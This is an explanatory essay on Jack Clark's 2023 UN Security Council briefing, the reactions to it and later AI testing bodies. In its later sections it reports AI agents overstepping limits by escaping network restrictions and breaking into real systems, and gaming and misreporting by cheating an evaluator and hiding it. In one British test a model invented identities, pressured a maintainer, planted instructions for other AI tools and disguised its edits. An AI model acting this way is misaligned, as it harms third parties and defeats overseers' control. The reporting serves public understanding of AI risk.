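# Jack Clark's July 2023 UN Security Council briefing on AI, and what followed

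## The meeting of 18 July 2023 and how the briefing was received

On 18 July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence. Clark told its members that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to companies, and that regulation should start with the ability to test what an AI system can do and where it fails. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also briefed the Council. The fifteen members then gave their views, and the meeting ended without a decision after a little over two hours.

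### The Council and the British presidency

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. The Council makes decisions by passing resolutions, which can bind every country in the UN. Members negotiate a text and vote on it, and it needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member to pass. At a briefing, outside speakers inform the Council and members read out statements, but nobody has to agree to anything. The Council invited Clark and Zeng under rule 39 of its procedure, which allows it to invite people who can supply information. Such briefers cannot vote or take part in decisions.

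The Security Council presidency rotates monthly among its members. The president chairs the meetings and can schedule a theme, circulate a paper to steer the discussion and propose speakers, but cannot produce an outcome alone. Britain held the presidency in July 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, listed the AI briefing among the "signature events" of Britain's month. It also predicted that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI at all.

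By 7 June 2023, Britain had announced a summit on AI safety and set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models, so Clark's speech in July prompted neither. The UK government's press release that day, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, was mainly about the summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would host that autumn, and mentioned the Council briefing in a single sentence. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the summit in the release. On the day of the briefing, ministers again linked the session to the summit and the taskforce, in the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*. Digital Watch's *The UN Security Council session on AI for peace and security* (2023), a notice from a news service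 on digital policy, described the British aim as becoming a global leader in AI regulation.

The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, framed the discussion in a concept note, the paper a Council president circulates before a themed meeting. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, gave the benefits of AI as much attention as the dangers. AI might help the UN monitor ceasefires in real time, clear mines more accurately and forecast where people would flee, as the UN refugee agency was already trying to do. The dangers she listed were biological risks, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. She asked members how to promote safe development, how the UN's peace work could use AI, and how the Council could keep AI from making conflicts worse. None of her questions concerned the companies that build the technology,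 a subject Clark raised in his briefing.

### What Clark said

Clark left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to help form Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with ChatGPT. He spoke by video, according to *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) contains the official verbatim record of the speech, and Clark posted his own script on his website.

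Clark began with his conclusion that governments should come together, "develop State capacity" and make powerful AI a shared project of the whole of society. He used "State capacity" to mean, roughly, governments' own people, equipment and powers for understanding and overseeing AI. He then recalled that the British company DeepMind had published research ten years earlier on teaching an AI system to play Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023 the same techniques had produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated dogfights, steadied the plasma in fusion reactors and designed parts of computer chips. Companies had the computers, data and money for this work, and he expected them to keep setting its direction.

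Clark said AI systems threaten peace because they can be misused and are unpredictable. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. He compared developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. Users find purposes for a system that its developers didn't foresee, and faults missed during development may appear once it is in use.

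Clark then used an openly dramatic analogy, asking his listeners to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a technology, sold at the speed of a computer and getting cheaper and more capable over time. He argued that whoever can sell a substitute for labour gains political influence, and that only companies could currently do so. He asked, without answering, who should have access to artificial experts if anyone with enough money and data can create one, who should be allowed to make and sell them, and which kinds governments should permit.

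The analogy led Clark to propose testing AI as rigorously as emergency services and armies test people before trusting them with critical work. He noted that the European Union, China, the United States and Britain had all included testing in their AI plans. But there were no standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing the most advanced systems. That made it hard for governments to write rules that would hold developers to account, and it gave companies what he called an "information advantage" over governments.

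Clark ended by arguing that reliable evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a system can do, how people can misuse it and how it fails, would let governments hold companies accountable and let companies earn public trust. Without them, he said, the world risked regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, and the future would pass to a few private actors.

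Clark addressed his requests to governments in general rather than to the Security Council as a body. He proposed no resolution or new international body, and he warned against "grand policy ideas" that lack measurements to support them.

### Two texts of one speech

*AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the post that carries Clark's script, calls testing "the most useful thing we can work on". In the UN record, it is only "a useful thing that we can do". Anyone quoting the speech has to choose between these versions, because the script makes testing the top priority rather than one good idea among several.

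Clark probably used the plural, and a UN editor probably changed it to the singular. A machine transcript of the audio, in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, has "the useful things we can do are to work on developing ways to test". Machine transcripts contain errors, but Lederer (2023), the Associated Press reporter at the UN, also quoted the plural "are to work on" in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*. She introduced the quotation with "the most useful things" in her own words. It remains uncertain whether Clark said "most". The surrounding argument fits the script better than the record, since in both texts he went on to say that any sensible approach to regulation "will start with" the ability to evaluate a system.

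The UN record also makes one of Clark's requests less clear. In his script, Clark wrote that it would make sense for governments to find ways to invest in better testing, and in the machine transcript he says that they "should invest in this area". In the UN record, countries rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest in the area", which reads like a description of something already under way. At another point, Clark spoke more bluntly than he had written. His script had "we do not fully understand these systems", but "fully" is missing from both the record and the transcript.

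Clark estimated that his speech differed from his script by about 20 words, with no real change of substance. The count looks low, because he also reworded the lines on fighter pilots and on the pace of progress. He seems to be right about the substance, allowing for the UN's editing.

His preface to the script matters more than these variants because in it he made a claim that he put less plainly to the Council. He named two central issues for AI in this century: the safety of the technology, and the political power created by its development, which was going to private companies. He wrote that many people working on AI policy and safety rank safety above the concentration of power, but he thought the two were linked. A world that solved safety but left power concentrated would be so unstable, he thought, that "the fact you solved safety may not mean much". He called this a "somewhat controversial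 position" and promised to write more about it. In the speech itself, he presented the concentration of power as a fragility on top of misuse and unpredictability, and raised it again in the passage on labour.

### The replies in the chamber

Guterres spoke before Clark, so he was not responding to Clark's briefing. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he welcomed calls from some countries for a new UN body on AI, and named as models the international agencies for nuclear energy and civil aviation, and the panel that assesses climate science for governments. He was also convening an advisory board to report by the end of the year on options for governing AI worldwide, a plan he had mentioned publicly on 6 July. He and Clark agreed that governments lacked expertise in AI, which Guterres called "a huge skills gap around AI in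 Governments". Guterres wanted to gather expertise in a UN body, while Clark wanted governments to build their own capacity and did not say through which institutions they should cooperate.

Zeng, who followed Clark, made the day's only proposal for a new body within the Council. He suggested a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts could study near-term and long-term problems, agree on the science more easily than diplomats could, and advise the members. He also warned of greater danger than Clark had, telling the Council that both present and future AI carried a risk of human extinction and that nobody had yet given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people.

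Of the fifteen members, only Switzerland attributed a point to Clark by name. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, called for a common framework shared by governments, businesses, civil society and researchers, and said Clark had made the need for one "very clear". Most of the others thanked the briefers and went on to their own statements. Malta's ambassador thanked only Guterres and the British presidency. This is weak evidence of how the briefing was received, because delegations come to such meetings with speeches already written. Brazil's ambassador, for example, opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had produced, and Russia's representative read out an answer he had got from an AI system while preparing.

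China came closest to Clark on testing. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle of AI", so that people could "press the pause button at critical moments", and he asked leading technology companies to set up clear lines of accountability. He also attacked developed countries that form "exclusive small clubs" and block the technological progress of others, and wanted each country to be free to govern AI in its own way. That would leave little room for the common standards Clark said were missing, unless China helped write them. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, cited work under way in the United States, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a White House meeting with AI companies in May.

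Several members wanted firmer rules than Clark had asked for. Ecuador called for a legally binding international framework. Mozambique favoured a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence. The United Arab Emirates wanted agreed rules "before it is too late", but warned that overregulation would hurt emerging economies.

Brazil and Ghana doubted that the Council should lead on AI. Sérgio França Danese, for Brazil, said it was premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter, because civilians had developed most of it and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana's representative also did not want the work to be "the preserve of the Security Council", since the wider membership had an equal stake in it.

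Russia objected to the premise of the meeting. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, found no concrete argument in the British concept note for linking AI to peace and security, and said a proper expert discussion would probably take years. He cited the briefers in support, saying they had given him the impression that the technology was young and the unknowns far outnumbered the knowns. He thought this was a reason for the Council to wait, whereas Clark had argued that ignorance about AI systems was a reason for governments to start testing them. Polyanskiy also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

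Yet Polyanskiy was closer to Clark on the power of companies than most others at the meeting were. He complained that digital technology was concentrating economic power in a small group of companies and elites, and that governments had always lagged behind the private sector in regulating it. He said states should take the lead, acting separately under their own laws, and he blamed American companies and intelligence services for much of the harm.

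No delegation put forward a text, and the Council took no vote. Zeng had suggested a working group, but no member took up the idea in its statement.

### The press and the commentators

The Associated Press ran a headline about Clark that was stronger than his speech. Its reporter, Lederer, wrote that he told the Council that the big companies "can't be trusted to guarantee the safety" of AI systems. Clark said that development should not be left "solely" to the private sector, which still allows companies a large part in it. His script uses the word "trust" only once, where he says that companies can earn it. The headline is a reasonable inference from his argument, since outside tests would be unnecessary if the companies' word were enough. But he did not say it, and a reader who saw only the headline would have taken his case for shared oversight as a denunciation of his own industry.

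The stronger reading of Clark's remarks appeared in India, where Down To Earth's *We cannot leave AI safety in hands of tech giants* (2023) had him saying that the companies "can’t be entrusted" with safety. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* more carefully summarised him as finding it inadequate to leave AI solely to the private sector. Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* opened with the Chinese and American statements rather than Clark's, and VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opened with Guterres and his proposed UN body.

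One complaint among people worried about AI safety was that Clark had said too little. The day after the meeting, Greg estimated in *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the risk of human extinction from uncontrollable AI had received about 1% of the time and deserved about 99%. He linked to a Twitter exchange about Clark's silence on the subject, and praised China for its "pause button" and Mozambique for its talk of a treaty. The observation about Clark is correct, since he spoke of unpredictable behaviour and biological weapons but never of people losing control of AI altogether, although Guterres had raised existential risk just before him and Zeng raised extinction just after. Whether the subject deserved 99% of the time depends on how near one thinks the danger is, and Greg thought it might arrive within the decade.

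In *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, Jerome Glenn (2023) of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, pointed out that speakers treated the private sector as the only developer of AI and did not mention government programmes. Clark's speech shares this weakness, since it always presents companies as the builders of AI and governments as the remedy. Glenn also complained that no one had distinguished today's narrow systems from a future general intelligence, which might need different rules. He thought that every member except Russia seemed to favour a UN framework for governing AI. This overstates the position of at least two members, because the British and American statements praised several UN efforts without asking the UN to provide the framework.

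Some people already suspected that AI companies call for rules to protect themselves. In the fuller version of the Associated Press story, which ClickOrlando published, sceptics warned that regulation could favour rich early leaders, "led by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft", because smaller rivals would struggle with the cost of compliance. That list did not include Anthropic, but in October 2025, after Clark published an essay on the dangers of AI, the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported in Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

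## Why AI was said to threaten security: misuse, unpredictability and control by a few companies

Clark argued that AI threatens peace because people can misuse AI systems, the systems behave unpredictably, and a handful of companies control their development. He gave each point a few sentences and almost no evidence. By December 2026 there was much more evidence, though a good part of it came from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read it.

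### Misuse

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Clark expected it because the abilities that make a system useful also make it dangerous. A system that can explain to a vaccine researcher how a virus works can explain it to anyone else. He did not say how much a system would help a would-be attacker, and most of the later debate has been about that question.

The main reason for doubt is that making a virus takes practical skill. Books and papers already contain much of the theory, but someone who has never kept cells alive in a dish may fail however good the instructions are. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.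 For eight weeks in summer 2025, the novices worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory technique, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

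Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at almost every intermediate step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

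This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder in that respect. Better models and more practised users would make it easier, and the researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case.

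Anthropic reached a more worrying judgement about its later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at the higher one, CB-2, could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

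The trial's result and Anthropic's decision can both be right. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial, and CB-1 concerns people with some technical background, whereas the trial's participants were beginners at lab work. A trial also assumes that AI makes no difference unless strong evidence shows otherwise, while a company choosing safeguards can sensibly act as if the help is real until it can rule that out. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, which could matter a great deal when the goal is a weapon. But Anthropic's decision is a judgement about its own product, and it does not show that novices with Opus 5.5 would succeed where the novices of 2025 failed.

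The filters meant to prevent misuse also stop legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A month later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". That wording does not mean that anyone intended to make a weapon. But trained scientists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the trial of novices gives little guide to how much AI helps them. Clark's claim was only that such a system "may" help make biological weapons, and the evidence is consistent with it.

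### Unpredictability

Clark used "unpredictability" for two problems. The first is that people find uses for a system that its developers did not foresee. This is true of most general-purpose tools, and when the new use is harmful, it is misuse. The second, which Clark called more challenging, is that the system behaves in ways its developers neither intended nor found in testing.

His image of engines built without a science of combustion fits the second problem, unpredictability. Developers train an AI system on examples and rewards, then look at what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. One could reply that people ran useful steam engines for more than a century before physicists could properly explain them. But without a theory, makers have to learn a technology's limits by trial, as they did with early boilers, many of which exploded.

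The clearest example came between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, describes how the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got round network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models.

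The Scientific Panel linked such behaviour to how developers train agents. Training rewards whatever the developer measures, so an agent can learn to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring (reward tampering). An agent that has learned to treat the score as the goal may regard a security barrier as an obstacle to a higher score.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They argued that the main failure was the company's oversight, for which ordinary legal liability is an established remedy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already partly agreed in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it said the immediate lesson concerned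 the neglect of basic cybersecurity. But the Panel was more concerned that current training can give agents goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to or why they hid their cheating. So the objection corrects the Panel's emphasis, but the problem remains. The objection is also close to the view of Clark, who concluded that governments should hold AI developers accountable because AI is unpredictable.

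The incident was only partly unpredictable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said researchers had long warned of the combination behind it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They had foreseen this kind of event, though not when or where it would occur. Clark had expected hidden faults to appear after a system went into use, but these agents caused harm while OpenAI was still training and testing them.

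Smaller incidents suggest that the problem extended beyond one company or one bad setup. A model from Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed further cases from its own evaluations and everyday use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

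*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) described one case in which a small Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company responded to the findings by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

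The summer's incidents had already changed Anthropic's view of its own models. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", and said the recent disclosures had made it less certain. This is a small step on a scale Anthropic defines itself, but it fits Clark's claim that developers learn important things about their systems late. Bengio said in July 2026 that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported.

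### Control by a few companies

The third premise concerns the companies that make AI. Clark likened AI to labour and argued that companies selling something that can replace or boost human work would gain political influence. He did not explain how selling it would give them that influence.

Dependence is one possible route. A ministry or bank that has replaced much of its staff with rented AI cannot easily refuse its supplier's terms, and the supplier can change or withdraw all of it at once. Money is another, because wages that would have gone to many employees go instead to a few firms, which can spend the money on lobbying or buying rivals. Neither route is certain. Makers of tractors and computers also sold substitutes for labour without coming to rule anyone, and a customer with several interchangeable suppliers depends little on any one of them. The analogy works best if AI can replace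 many kinds of work at once and few firms can supply it.

Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Clark's forecast of a booming trade in machine work looks sound, and his company has been among its chief beneficiaries. But revenue is not the same as power. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with bills of that size depends heavily on investors and on the owners of chips and data centres, who gain influence over it.

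A December 2026 dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private, bears more directly on political influence. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They did not publish their methods or name the systems affected.

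Officials had struggled to describe the danger consistently. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a dispatch from the little-known news site The Rupture Brief, compared two notices of 2 December. In its own notice, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, described "a significant threat". In a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves,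 two of the most common encryption methods, could be at risk. Prince wrote "We were briefed on something", but he did not name who gave the briefing and said he could not yet share all the details.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards against new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

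This is close to what Clark meant by an information advantage. Private companies found weaknesses that any intelligence service would value greatly, decided when to report them, and could answer a reported request from one such service with a plan of their own. But the companies did not clearly overpower the state. By their own account, they reported the flaws promptly and let officials help decide what the public would learn. The NSA may also have known of some of the weaknesses already, though outsiders cannot tell. The joint statement mentions briefing only one government, whereas Clark had told the Council that the world's governments should share in developing powerful AI. For most of the countries he was addressing, two American companies and the US government now hold the advantage together.

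Open-weight models complicate his premise. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Guterres had told the Council just before Clark spoke that powerful models were already widely available and could cross borders "while leaving very little trace". The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed it first among open models on one independent index.

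Releasing models openly reduces the leading companies' control of AI, but it only partly answers Clark's concern, since the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones and companies build them too. Open release also makes misuse harder to prevent. Anthropic can block a user or tighten a filter, but a developer that has published a model cannot recall the copies. Spreading the technology therefore eases the problem in Clark's third premise, the power of a few firms, but worsens the one in his first by giving dangerous abilities to more people. He did not discuss this conflict in his speech.

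Governments can abuse AI as well. Guterres spoke of malicious use for "terrorist, criminal or State purposes" and passed on the UN human rights chief's alarm about authoritarian surveillance. Clark closed by hoping that ordinary citizens could hold their own against AI developers, and seemed to assume that governments would act only for the citizens. A state that can direct AI companies, or build equivalent systems itself, could concentrate power at least as dangerously as the companies could. Moving control from companies to governments would therefore help only where courts, legislatures or voters can restrain the governments.

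### What the speech left out

Clark said little about war, which is odd for a speech to the Security Council. He mentioned fighter pilots and armies only to illustrate technical progress and the value of testing. He did not discuss autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, although Guterres had just called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that kill without human control, and for humans to keep control of nuclear weapons. Clark also never mentioned cyberattacks, which the British concept note had listed among the dangers, though some of the best evidence for his premises later came from computer security.

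Clark also did not mention loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unpredictability is a milder problem, because developers may still be able to switch off a system that surprises them. People did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Scientific Panel warned that this did not assure control over more capable agents. It declined to predict that severe loss of control would happen. By then the Council had discussed the subject at a meeting on 23 September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described as its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told members there that the two main risks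 were misuse and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them.

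## Testing before regulation, and what national governments built

Clark told the Council that governments should learn to test AI systems, his one remedy for misuse, unpredictability and corporate control. Within about a year, Britain, the United States and the EU had set up bodies to oversee or test advanced AI. Plans for some of them were already public when he spoke.

### The argument for measuring first

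In Clark's view, a rule for AI has to refer to something a system can do or a way it fails, and a government cannot enforce the rule unless it can measure that ability or failure. Because nobody had standards for testing the most advanced systems in 2023, he argued, governments should invest in testing first.

A rule might forbid the release of any model that substantially helps people make biological weapons. To judge whether a model helps, the regulator needs to know how far the same people would get with a search engine and a textbook. It has to decide which people to study, since a beginner and a trained virologist get stuck in different places. It can't let either of them make a weapon, so it has to find harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It also has to set a numerical threshold for "substantially" and choose whether to test the model with the developer's filters on, as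 customers get it, or off, as someone who stole it might run it.

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at doubling a beginner's chance of success. The eight-week Boston laboratory trial was too small to show whether mid-2025 models exceeded that limit, so the regulator could neither ban nor clear them. Written biology tests are much quicker, but they measure what a model knows rather than what a person can do with it. For a rule like this, Clark was right that regulators need a way to measure models first and that they lacked one.

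His first step is weaker, because many useful rules don't refer to a model's abilities or faults. A law can require companies to guard their models against theft, protect whistleblowers or report accidents. It can cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, as the EU's AI Act does. It can also make developers pay for harm afterwards, which requires a court to work out what caused the harm but doesn't require testing in advance. Clark's argument works best for rules that separate safe models from dangerous ones before release.

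### Plans that predated the speech

In his speech, Clark praised four plans that relied on testing, according to the UN Security Council record. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its voluntary risk framework in January 2023. China had issued its rules on generative AI five days before the briefing, and Britain's summit and taskforce had been public since at least early June.

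The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023, three days after Clark spoke. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. Officials had been meeting AI companies since May, so the speech almost certainly had nothing to do with the commitments. They carried no penalties of their own, and the companies could choose their testers.

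### The testing bodies

The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its job is to find out what frontier AI can do and spot dangers before they reach the public. Developers give it models voluntarily, sometimes before release, and let it switch off the models' safety filters. The government gave it no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

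The American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine major models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

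*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration dropped Joe Biden's emphasis on managing risk in favour of winning a race with China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, saw a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. By August the White House had a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

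The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would answer to White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might soften findings to suit the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre more influence and money.

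No statute lets CAISI block a model, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as effectively the administration's current practice. Clark's argument leads to governments having the power to act on test results. If the paper is right, American officials have acquired some of that power, but without public rules or published results, so outsiders would struggle to find out why officials had held up a model.

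The EU has gone further in law. In early 2024 the Commission set up an AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers, demand access to a model for its own tests and order a model off the market. But companies still do most of the testing themselves, and they don't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

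China had the most direct control over release from the start. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration for public chatbots that could influence opinion. A technical standard of February 2024 called for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Much of this concerns what a chatbot may say, including about the state. Clark called China's emphasis on testing encouraging, but good tests are just as effective at enforcing bad rules.

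The testing institutes also work together through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores, so the "best practices" that Clark had said were missing did not yet exist for this newer kind of system.

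### The British test of July 2026

An AISI test in July 2026 showed how much a government tester can discover and how badly a test can go. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters, to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

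Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people, hid instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them, and left notes that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

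AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. One Mythos agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, so the numbers are not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

The institute was partly at fault. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, and nobody was watching the runs live, though the behaviour had started on 25 July. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and, by their own account, did not reconsider it quickly enough. The agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed, so bad prompts don't fully explain the behaviour.

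I think of the result as a point in favour of government testing all the same.

While measuring hacking skill, the institute found a readiness to deceive that it had not designed a test for. It had no product to protect, and it published its account, including the mistakes, a week later.

Private testing has gone wrong in similar ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) noted that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Testers remove safeguards and use realistic settings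 to see the worst a model can do, but those conditions also let it do real damage.

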